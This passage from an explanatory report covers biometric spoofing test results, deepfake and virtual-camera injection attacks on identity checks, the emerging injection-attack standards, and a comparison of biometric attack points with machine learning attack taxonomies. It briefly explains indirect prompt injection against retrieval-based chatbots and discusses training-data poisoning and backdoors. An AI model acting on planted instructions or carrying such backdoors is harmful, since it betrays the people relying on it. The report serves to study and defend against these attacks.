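| Derm C | 1.0% | 98.2–98.3% | 93.0–95.3% | 50.7% | 18.8% |

UNIFESP has by far the lowest IAPAR, but only because it rejected nearly everyone. A system that rejects every attempt has an IAPAR of zero, so the IAPAR is meaningful only alongside the rate at which a system rejects legitimate users.

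The results for jiiov show how averages can mislead in a real product. Its overall APCER was 27 per cent, about four times its rate on traditional fakes and little more than half its rate on ScreenSpoof fakes. On one scanner, the complete system accepted 30 per cent of the ScreenSpoof attacks and about 0.15 per cent of attempts by strangers using their own fingers, so an impostor was roughly 200 times as likely to be accepted with a fake made from a photographed smudge.

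Derm C's figures need caution. In another part of the competition, which tested only the detector, a program of the same name missed 1 to 3 per cent of traditional fakes and 40 to 58 per cent of ScreenSpoof ones. The large gap between its results in the two parts suggests a badly set threshold in the complete system more than an inability to recognise latex, but Orrù and colleagues do not explain it.

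Orrù and colleagues conclude that the problem of generalising to unknown attacks remains unsolved. The evidence is clearest for UNIFESP, which trained on data from competitions between 2009 and 2017, before the ScreenSpoof method was published. Its miss rate rose by about two thirds on one scanner and nearly doubled on the other. The other two teams used more recent collections and their companies' private data, so their systems may already have trained on ScreenSpoof fakes. If jiiov's did, its miss rate of 46 to 49 per cent is more worrying, because training on the attack did not stop it.

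Unfamiliar equipment can cause as much trouble as unfamiliar fakes. A second track tested contactless recognition, in which a phone photographs the finger. It had one entrant, Dermalog's Derm CL. The system correctly classified at least 95 per cent of images from two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, and its training data included images from the same cameras. On a Huawei phone it had not seen, accuracy fell to 56 per cent. There it caught almost every fake but rejected 93 per cent of genuine fingers.

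The organisers also tried adversarial examples, following the approach that Casula and colleagues had used for latex fingers. They altered images of fakes to fool a substitute network, then gave them to the competitors' detectors. The miss rate (APCER) of jiiov rose on four of seven materials, in one case from 31 to 78 per cent. UNIFESP caught more of the fakes than before, apparently because its design had little in common with the substitute network. Derm C often could not extract any features from the altered images. Such failures don't count as misses, so Derm C's APCER fell to almost nothing, while up to 88 per cent of the images on one material produced no decision. If an operator rejects images that produce no decision, these failures keep the fakes out.

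The organisers supplied these altered images as files, without casting them in latex or capturing them with a sensor. This part of the competition therefore did not test presentation attacks as the standards define them, although presentation attacks were the competition's subject.

### When the camera belongs to the attacker

A customer who opens a bank account from home may have to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie or short video. A server compares the two faces. The camera is in the customer's phone or laptop, where the bank cannot inspect it, and everything the bank receives has passed through a device the customer controls.

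Schneier warned about this arrangement in 1999, when he imagined someone injecting a digital copy of a victim's thumbprint. Presentation attack detection (PAD) does not address it directly, because the attacker doesn't need to show anything to a sensor. The attacker can install a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera, and play a video through it. The video may be a deepfake, in which software has put the victim's face on the attacker's head.

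Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* say injection attacks are easier to scale than presentation attacks, because a presentation attack takes manual work each time, while an attacker who has found a way to inject data into a system can repeat the attack in volume.

European standards committees could draw on ISO/IEC 30107 for presentation attacks and ISO/IEC 19792 for evaluating biometric systems in general, but they had no standard for injection attacks. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) therefore published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). It defines an injection attack as replacing the captured sample with another before feature extraction. CEN approved the specification provisionally for an initial three years and planned to ask its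 members after two years whether to make it a full European standard.

SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), from the Swedish standards institute, is probably the 2024 text reissued as a national standard. It is listed as a first edition of 37 pages with the same scope. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* gives the same length for a 2025 Slovenian issue, which is identical to the CEN text.

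### How "type 2" survived

CEN's specification covers only what it calls type 2 attacks, a label that comes from the IBM list. Its planned international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, also covers only these attacks.

The first working draft of the successor, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), makes the link explicit. Its introduction shows the nine points of attack from 30107-1 in a diagram and cites the 2001 article by Ratha, Connell and Bolle in the *IBM Systems Journal* as the diagram's source. In 30107-1 itself, the 2016 caption called the diagram "inspired by" an earlier work, and the 2023 caption gave no credit.

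Type 2 is still an attack between the sensor and the feature extractor, as point 2 was in 2001. The number could survive because the main revisions (the IBM researchers' own eleven points, the INCITS list and the Cagliari version) all kept 1 for the sensor and 2 for the connection behind it. A committee writing a standard for "type 6" or "type 8" attacks would first have had to choose which list to follow, because those numbers refer to different points in different versions.

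The meaning of an attack at point 2 has broadened since 2001, however, when the typical attack replayed a recording over a connection. A virtual camera replaces the sensor altogether, and the data may be created only at the moment of the attack. Neither fits neatly into a category defined by a channel, but 30107-1 excludes replaced sensors, so they had to be classified elsewhere.

### Method and instrument

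CEN distinguishes the injection attack method, which is how the attacker gets data into the system, from the injection attack instrument, which is the data itself. An attack type is a combination of the two, so the same deepfake sent through a virtual camera and through a tampered phone app counts as two attack types.

ISO/IEC's draft divides injection methods into two types. In one, the attacker supplies a false capture device, such as a virtual camera, an external video capture card or an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer). In the other, the attacker leaves the real camera alone but replaces its data in transit, for example by hooking, which means intercepting an app's request for a picture and returning a different one.

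The difficulty of an injection attack depends on the device. Virtual cameras for computers are easy to find. On a phone, the attacker usually has to remove the operating system's restrictions and work out how the app calls the camera, unless someone has already published a modified system that does this.

The draft's attack instruments include unaltered recordings, deepfakes prepared in advance or generated live, faces of people who do not exist, and morphed images. The presentation attack standard excludes morphing, but an applicant who injects a morphed image in place of his selfie can open an account that several people share.

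Separating attack methods from attack instruments is useful because each needs a different defence. An app can counter methods by checking for virtual cameras, emulators and tampered phones, and by encrypting what it sends. To detect instruments, it can look for flaws in the image or issue a challenge. ISO/IEC's draft recommends both kinds of defence, since an attacker would then need both a working injection method and a convincing fake.

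The challenges resemble those the IBM researchers proposed. The app may ask the user to turn her head, or it may make the camera change focus and check that the picture changes to match. The order of the challenges should be unpredictable, and the drafters suggest that more than a hundred possible orders would keep an attacker from preparing a video for each. Five different actions allow 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), while two head movements allow only two.

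Challenges work against recordings, but an attacker with live face-swapping software can do what the app asks, and the software will make the victim's face do it too. The drafters acknowledge that face swapping is particularly well suited to attacking challenge-based systems. They expect flaw detection to help, because a live deepfake usually has more defects than one the attacker has had time to refine. A challenge can therefore make an attack easier to detect by pushing the attacker to use a live deepfake, but only while live deepfakes have more defects.

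A more basic defence would be a camera that signs its pictures with a secret key, as the IBM researchers suggested for fingerprint sensors. Both documents exclude evaluating such cryptographic mechanisms, though ISO/IEC's draft requires cryptographic protection for the channel. The experts in Biometric Update's article think signed camera data is technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, partly because so many consumer cameras are unprotected.

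### Looking for one way in

Presentation attack tests measure how often fakes succeed. Under ISO/IEC's draft, a laboratory testing for injection attacks looks for a single successful attack that it can repeat, and the draft defines error rates only for genuine users. The approaches differ because an attacker can run a repeatable injection all night, whereas a latex finger that works one time in fifty poses a modest risk.

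At the draft's Substantial level, the laboratory tries at least two injection methods and ten kinds of instrument, and spends about 25 working days on the whole evaluation. The High level requires three methods, 15 kinds of instrument and at least 30 days. If the laboratory cannot inject anything in the time allowed, it need not make any deepfakes. It must also run at least 300 honest transactions, to check that the product does not resist attacks by refusing everyone, as UNIFESP nearly did. The recommended ceiling of 15 per cent for wrongful rejections is generous, since a product at that limit would turn away about one honest applicant in seven.

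A product does not automatically fail when an attack succeeds, whether through a virtual camera on a laptop or by hooking a phone app. The laboratory first scores the effort the attack took, on a scale adapted from smartcard testing and similar to the one Henniger and colleagues used. The new scale adds the effort of devising the attack to the effort of repeating it.

| Factor (devising + repeating) | Virtual camera | Hooked phone app |
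|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 3 | 6 + 4 |
| Expertise | 2 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Scrutiny by staff | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | 10 | 21 |

A total of 10 to 19 is Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Moderate, and 40 or more High. Either attack would cause a product to fail at the Substantial level, which requires resistance to all attacks scoring up to 39. The victim's face adds nothing to the score because anyone can find a photograph online. A trained operator watching remotely would add 5 points, which would not change either result.

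If the only successful attack scores 40 or more, the product passes at the Substantial level and the laboratory records the attack as a residual risk. That risk can grow even if the product does not change. For example, an attack might score 41, including 9 points because it requires an expert. If someone publishes a tool a year later that lets a beginner carry it out, the score falls to 32 and the product would fail the test it once passed. A certificate for injection resistance can therefore go out of date before the software does, so a buyer should check its date as well as its level.

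### Status in 2026

The French standards body AFNOR proposed the international standard in October 2024. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) names Kévin Carta as project leader, and the later draft relies on several of his papers on injecting video into face recognition systems. The first working draft followed in April 2025. In mid-2026 the catalogue still listed ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* as a working draft, with a round of comments closed. The proposal's timetable runs to July 2027, so the scores and levels may still change. According to Biometric Update, one idea under discussion is a minimum, internationally recognised list of injection methods, so that vendors and regulators assess risk in the same terms.

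In June 2026 the American laboratory iBeta began offering evaluations against the European specification, without waiting for the international standard. In Biometric Update's sponsored post *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), iBeta's David Yambay calls the specification a stopgap and expects the international standard to be more comprehensive. He also says that an approaching European deadline is forcing many vendors to get tested. Biometric Update reports that ETSI 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, already makes injection testing mandatory.

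## Attack points compared with lifecycle taxonomies of machine learning attacks, 2016 to 2026

The standards committees kept the label "type 2" for an injected video because it shows where the false data enters. People who study attacks on machine learning in general would call the same video an evasion attack at the deployment stage, which does not show which cable or app the video came through. Three of their schemes overlap with the IBM list enough to compare point by point, and each sorts attacks by a different criterion.

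### A pipeline, three circles and a list of aims

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) drew the scheme that looks most like the IBM diagram. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* describes a system in use as a four-step pipeline. The system collects input from sensors or stored data, processes it digitally, passes it to the model, and sends the output to another system or a person to act on. In a self-driving car, a camera films a road sign, software turns the film into pixel values, the model recognises a stop sign, and the car brakes. An attacker can manipulate the collection or processing of the data, corrupt the model, or tamper with the output.

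Training is a separate phase in this scheme. An attacker who can read the training data can build a substitute for the model and test attacks on it. An attacker who can also modify the data can insert false examples or change existing ones. The most powerful attacker changes the learning algorithm, an attack Papernot and colleagues call logic corruption. They also sort attackers by their goals and by how much they know about the model.

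Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out NIST's taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its main diagram for models that classify or predict, which include face matchers, shows attackers' goals and capabilities rather than components and connections. Three circles represent the goals, which are to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong answers, or to extract private information. Six capabilities surround the circles, including control over training data, control over source code, and permission to send the model queries. Each kind of attack appears next to the capabilities it requires.

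NIST also numbers attacks, but according to the attacker's goal. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters, has three numbers. It is NISTAML.011 if the goal is to make the system unavailable, NISTAML.026 if the goal is to make it give wrong answers, and NISTAML.051 as an attack through a supplier. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the page that carries this index, but did not describe it there. In the IBM list, by contrast, overwriting a template is point 6 whatever the intruder's goal.

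MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each moment. The 2026.07 version has 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access, exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and impact. One technique is collecting the public datasets and models that a target company uses. ATLAS rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, where realised means that somebody has used it in a real attack.

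### Three clocks

Suppose a company collects ten million photographs of faces in 2023, trains a feature extractor on them in 2024 and sells it to a bank, which installs it in 2025. A customer enrols her face in March 2026. In June, a cash dispenser takes two seconds to recognise her.

The 2001 IBM diagram describes those two seconds. It shows the components in the order data passes through them, but not when an attacker reached any of them. An intruder could have overwritten the customer's template on any day between March and June.

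A lifecycle taxonomy covers a longer period than an attack-point model, from when somebody collects the photographs to when the bank retires the system. NIST divides this period into two main stages, training and deployment, and the two-second use in June falls under deployment along with every other use. Papernot and colleagues cover both timescales, with a pipeline for the moment of use and a separate phase for training.

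ATLAS organizes attacks by the attacker's steps, which may begin with reading the target company's research papers, so it is not strictly a taxonomy of lifecycle stages. An attacker may poison the training data before gaining any access to the company's systems, or break in first and poison the data from there.

### The eight points and their counterparts

The table sets the 2001 list beside the three schemes and marks the entries on either side that have no partner.

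| IBM point, 2001 | Closest counterpart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor | Physical-world evasion | The attacker shows a camera something that makes a trained model give the wrong answer. |
| 2. Sensor to feature extractor | Evasion, in part | A false input counts as evasion, but a replayed recording may show the victim's real face. |
| 3. Feature extractor | Model poisoning or control of source code, in part | Both change what the component does, though the machine learning attacks usually come before installation. |
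| 4. Feature extractor to matcher | Direct manipulation of model inputs | The attacker writes the numbers that the model receives and needs no object or image. |
| 5. Matcher | Model poisoning or control of source code, in part | Whoever controls the matcher or the model can choose its output. |
| 6. Template database | Poisoning or data theft | Altering a template changes later decisions, as altering training data does, and copying one exposes personal data. |
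| 7. Database to matcher | **None** | The attacker changes neither the model nor the stored data, only the copy used in one comparison. |
| 8. Matcher to application | Output tampering, in the 2016 pipeline only | The pipeline ends by sending the output to another system, while NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies. |
| **None** | Poisoning of the data that trains the feature extractor | The IBM diagram begins at the sensor, when any training is over. |
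| **None** | Model theft | In the IBM list an attacker may replace a component but never copies one. |
| **None** | Membership inference | The attacker finds out whether a person's data helped to train the model, and the IBM diagram contains no training data. |
| **None** | Reconnaissance and attack staging | ATLAS includes what the attacker does before touching the system. |

Points 1 and 4 have the most exact counterparts. Papernot and colleagues separate attackers who can change the values a model receives from those who can reach it only through the pipeline. The second kind must find changes that survive every step before the model. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers printed doctored images, photographed the printouts and fed the photographs to an object recogniser, which still misclassified them. In another, researchers printed a pattern on glasses frames,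 and a face recognition model misidentified the wearer. Like someone who presents a gelatine finger to a fingerprint reader, these attackers work at the sensor because they have no access to anything behind it.

### A matcher that gives the right answer

Point 2 matches evasion less closely than it seems to. Strictly, evasion means making the model misclassify something, but Vassilev and colleagues apply the term more loosely in their examples from outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for American state agencies, mostly by people seeking unemployment benefits. Some wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures and videos of other people. A New Jersey man later used wigs in a $2.5 million fraud.

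When someone plays a video of the victim to the camera, the matcher correctly matches the face to the victim. The attack exploits the assumption that the victim is in front of the camera, which Schneier had separated from the question of matching in 1999. A doctored image exploits a fault in what the model learned, whereas a replayed one would work just as well against a perfect model. NIST's term covers both because both end with the system accepting the wrong person.

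The difference affects the choice of defence. Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up so far. Adversarial training adds doctored inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. Randomized smoothing takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input. In formal verification, engineers try to prove that small changes to the input cannot change the answer. All three help a model give the right answer when someone tampers with the input. The matcher already gives the right answer for the video, so an engineer who classified the video as evasion and applied these defences would improve the only component that had worked and would not stop the attack.

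### What the machine learning schemes leave to others

NIST's taxonomy omits the channels between components by design. Vassilev and colleagues write that AI systems are open both to attacks on their statistical nature and to attacks that more closely resemble ordinary cybersecurity threats, including those on the platforms where the systems run. They cover the first kind and leave the second to existing taxonomies. Papernot and colleagues similarly exclude the theft of training data from the machine that stores it, which they call a traditional access control problem.

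This is a sensible division of labour for researchers who study machine learning. It suits a bank less well, because the bank has to defend the whole system, and a thief can choose an attack that doesn't target learning and that the machine learning team isn't responsible for. For example, the thief could change "reject" to "accept" on the way to the cash dispenser.

ATLAS is broader here because its tactics include stealing credentials, moving from one machine to the next and copying files out. Copying a template database fits its definitions of collection and exfiltration fairly well, but those definitions don't specify which part of a recognition system the data came from.

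The attack most similar to points 6 and 7 is indirect prompt injection, which is in the other half of NIST's taxonomy, on generative AI. Many chatbots look up documents while they answer and add what they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker plants instructions in material that the chatbot will later read. The model is unchanged, but stored data that the system consults during use determines the output. An altered template works the same way. The similarity ends there, because a template is data for comparison and contains no instructions.

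### What the IBM list has no place for

Training is the largest gap. The Trojan horse at point 3 changes a program, whereas someone who poisons the training images can leave every program exactly as its authors wrote it. A scheme with a training stage also gives a designer something to measure, namely the share of the data that an attacker controls. Papernot and colleagues cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li on this. If a learning algorithm has to keep its error rate down to ε whatever the attacker does, the share β of examples he can alter must satisfy

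β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent of the examples, and for an error rate of 1 in 1,000 it is just under 1 in 1,000. This is a worst case over all possible data, and a clumsy attacker would do less damage with the same share of examples. The limit applies only to the overall error rate, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged, so it does not guarantee protection against backdoors.

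The IBM list also has no number for model theft. In 2001 a copy of the vendor's matcher would mainly have been useful for practising an attack. Copies became more valuable with learned extractors, because an attacker can use the network's gradient to design a disguise. In the coloured-glasses experiment, attackers with a copy of the network succeeded far more often than those who had to design the glasses on a different one. Stealing the extractor, or reproducing it by sending it queries, can therefore make an attack at the sensor practical.

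The list also leaves out the attacker's knowledge, as the Cagliari group found when it combined the points with its own method. Papernot and colleagues sort attacks at the time of use in a grid, with rows for what the attacker knows and can reach and columns for what he wants. Adler's hill climbing would go in the row for attackers who know nothing about the model but can send it inputs and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues divide that row into attacks that use the model's scores and attacks that use only its final answer. Adler and Uludag's argument about hiding the score depended on these distinctions, but classifying an attack only as point 4 leaves them out.

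### Is enrolment a kind of training?

Enrolment, which the IBM researchers added to their diagram in 2002, is the closest stage in it to training. Both happen before normal use and take in labelled examples, and a false example in either does lasting harm.

Enrolment and training are the same step when a matcher is a nearest-neighbour model, a type that Papernot and colleagues mention. Such a model has no parameters to adjust, so its training consists only of storing examples, which it then compares with each new input. A matcher that compares a face with a customer's stored samples works this way, and overwriting one of the samples would be data poisoning under any of the three schemes.

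But the customer's enrolment does not alter the feature extractor, which somebody else trained on other people's faces. A false template affects only the accounts it is compared with, while a poisoned extractor may affect every account. If the bank deletes a false template, the harm stops with the next comparison, but deleting a poisoned photograph changes nothing until the manufacturer retrains the network, which by then may be in other companies' products. The backdoor attacks that Le Roux and colleagues tested needed poisoned training images and then an accomplice who enrolled wearing the trigger, and "enrolment" describes only the second step.

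*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) lists attacks in a single sequence of pipeline phases: data collection, training and testing data, feature extraction, the learning algorithm, the trained model and re-training. Each phase has one attack except the trained model, which has two, evasion and theft. In form, this is the closest match to the IBM list, with seven entries to IBM's eight. However, feature extraction happens during both training and use, and a single sequence cannot show which of the two an attacker interfered with. The last entry, poisoning during re-training, covers template self-update, which the IBM list does not include.

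### A hijacked camera in Shanghai

Starting in 2018, two people in China got past the face recognition check on a local government's tax system. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that they set up a shell company, sent invoices through the system to supposed clients and collected $77 million. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS record, they used a virtual camera app to feed the face recognition service a generated video, which the service accepted as the victim. They then sent the invoices under the victim's identity.

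AVID and ATLAS classified the attack themselves. The other three rows apply each scheme's own definitions.

| Scheme | Classification of the hijacked camera |
|---|---|
| IBM list, 2001 | Point 2, between the sensor and the feature extractor |
| Papernot and colleagues | An integrity attack during use, through the pipeline, with no knowledge of the model needed |
| NIST | Evasion at the deployment stage, by an attacker who controls the input |
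| AVID | Adversarial example at the deployment stage |
| ATLAS | A chain of steps that ends with model access, initial access and impact |

AVID's label, "adversarial example", is the least helpful. It implies that the attackers found a weakness in the network and computed an image to exploit it, but nothing in the record requires that explanation. A generated video of the right person's face would presumably match that person's template. An engineer who took the label literally would start by retraining the network.

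The IBM number identifies the failed part as the link between a real camera and the software that relies on it. The remedies follow almost directly, and ISO/IEC's draft already recommends them. But a student who injected a cartoon as a prank would also be classified under "point 2", and the label omits where the attackers got the victim's face and what they did after gaining access.

ATLAS is the only one of these classifications that would prompt anyone to examine the invoices as well as the face recognition system. It puts the deception of that system under initial access, the tactic for getting a first foothold, which also covers the use of a stolen password. The theft came later, through the invoices, so the tax office could also have stopped the fraud by checking whether a new company with large invoices had any real customers.

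MITRE added a similar case in December 2025. As Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, testers at the biometric firm iProov used widely available face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass liveness checks on a phone, in a test environment. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* gives the record ten steps. The testers streamed the deepfake to the phone, where the virtual camera app put it in place of the real camera's picture. The last step is financial harm, which they could have caused but did not. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks must make.)

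In Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, iProov presents MITRE's acceptance of the case as recognition that the danger now goes beyond presentation attacks. The company has a commercial interest in saying so. Its distinction between presentation and camera-injection attacks is the same one, in different words, that the IBM researchers made between points 1 and 2 twenty-four years earlier.

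ATLAS can express that distinction through its definition of model access, though it has no separate category for it. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where the system collects its data. An attack at the sensor would count as physical access, and a hijacked camera as access through the service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which MITRE's testers attacked a commercial face identification service in the physical world. The IBM list would record all of it as point 1, although the exercise's ten steps include finding valid accounts and running code through the service's programming interface.

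### What the reference lists contain

The machine learning researchers' references contain little evidence that they worked from the biometric list, despite the close resemblance. Barreno and colleagues, whose axes the later schemes build on, cited nothing on biometrics in 2006.

None of the 116 works that Papernot and colleagues cite is by Ratha, Connell or Bolle, or about the points of attack on a biometric system. They do cite Anil Jain, whose group reprinted the eight points in 2008, but for a 1999 review of data clustering. They also cite a 2015 attack that uses a model's confidence scores to recover information about its training data, but not Adler, who had rebuilt faces from match scores in 2003. The cited work closest to biometric security is the 2016 experiment that used printed glasses to attack a face recognition network, and it includes no list of attack points.

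They also say that their threat model differs from earlier efforts by considering the entire data pipeline instead of the learning algorithm in isolation. This is a fair description of the general machine learning work they cite. But biometric researchers had been examining the whole pipeline for fifteen years, and the Cagliari group had already combined that analysis with the machine learning one in its 2015 review. Someone who knew that work would probably have mentioned it here.

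A missing citation is weaker evidence than a present one. Papernot and colleagues warn that they could not cite everything and chose representative works, and people also pick up ideas from talks and colleagues without citing them. Still, the eight points were easy to find and cite, and many biometric papers did cite them.

NIST's reference list has no entry under Ratha, Bolle or Matsumoto. Battista Biggio, who led the Cagliari group's work on poisoned face templates, has six entries as first author, on spam-like classification tasks, support vector machines, malware and the history of the field. They do not include the 2012 attack on face templates or the 2015 review.

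One of the six does have an indirect link to the IBM list. Vassilev and colleagues set out to unify two earlier frameworks for classifying attacks, and one of these is *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of adversarial machine learning by Biggio and Fabio Roli. Biggio, who had worked with the IBM list in 2015, therefore helped to write a source that NIST used ten years later. However, NIST shares with the Cagliari group the division into goals, knowledge and capabilities, which the group had before it took up the attack points and had partly got from Berkeley. NIST's taxonomy does not include the attack points themselves, which would be the evidence of a biometric contribution.

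ATLAS shows its origins more clearly than the other two. The field for general references is empty for all 16 of its tactics, but 14 have a second field that links to the matching entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. The exceptions are model access and attack staging, the two tactics that only make sense for AI.

### Gelatine fingers in the history of the field

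Unlike NIST, *Wild Patterns* includes biometrics in its history of attacks on machine learning. Biggio and Roli place the gelatine fingers before the first attacks on spam filters, which date from 2004 and are where many accounts begin.

This establishes only who came first, and only if the field is defined broadly. The fingerprint matchers of 2002 mostly followed hand-written rules, so a gelatine finger did not exploit a learned error. Matsumoto's work belongs to the field if the field covers attacks on pattern recognition, but is only related to it if the field is limited to attacks on learning. Biggio and Roli came from a group that worked on both, so they had reason to prefer the broad definition.

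Vassilev and colleagues begin earlier still, with 1988 work by Kearns and Li that they list as an early example of evasion. This looks like a mistake, because the work concerns errors that an adversary puts into training examples, and Papernot and colleagues discuss it under poisoning. The result is purely theoretical, and nobody has suggested that it led to the gelatine finger attacks.

### Ordinary security practice as a common source

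A simpler explanation for the likeness is that both groups analysed similar systems in the same way. Software engineers have drawn data-flow diagrams since the 1970s to show programs, stored data and whatever moves between them. A security reviewer can ask what an attacker could do to each item in such a diagram. Whether or not the IBM researchers worked this way, anyone who did would have arrived at their eight points, and would probably have gone on to add enrolment and the protected application, as the researchers did in 2002.

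The machine learning researchers acknowledge what they borrowed from computer security. Papernot and colleagues organise attackers' goals by confidentiality, integrity and availability, which they call the classical model in security, and add privacy. NIST uses nearly the same set. ATLAS has borrowed more over time. The four tactics that MITRE has added since 2023 (privilege escalation, credential access, command and control, and lateral movement) all come from ATT&CK. In biometrics, the IBM researchers cited Schneier, a cryptographer. If the two traditions share an origin, it is more likely to be in computer security than in either of them.

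The vocabulary of the 2021 list of attacks by phase also suggests that it did not come from the biometric list. The 2021 list assigns "polymorphic" and "metamorphic" attacks to feature extraction, and those terms come from the study of computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection. A writer who had started from the biometric list would more likely have borrowed "replay" or "Trojan horse".

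Oddities shared by two attack lists are better evidence of copying than shared sensible choices, which people can make independently. Historians of manuscripts use shared errors in the same way. The injection standards use the term "type 2" only because the IBM researchers numbered the channel after the sensor, and Russu's diagram keeps the first seven numbers and changes the eighth. Papernot's pipeline and NIST's circles have no such oddities. They lack inherited numbers, separate entries for channels, and a store of reference samples, which a general classifier would not need.

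The matches and gaps in the table are also what one would expect if the schemes were developed independently. The schemes all include the input, the features and the output, which every recognition system has. They differ on the template database and its channel, which a spam filter lacks, and on training, which the fingerprint matchers of 2001 mostly did not need. This pattern does not rule out borrowing, because a careful borrower would also have dropped the irrelevant entries and added the missing ones. But none of the citations found in these schemes needs borrowing to explain it.
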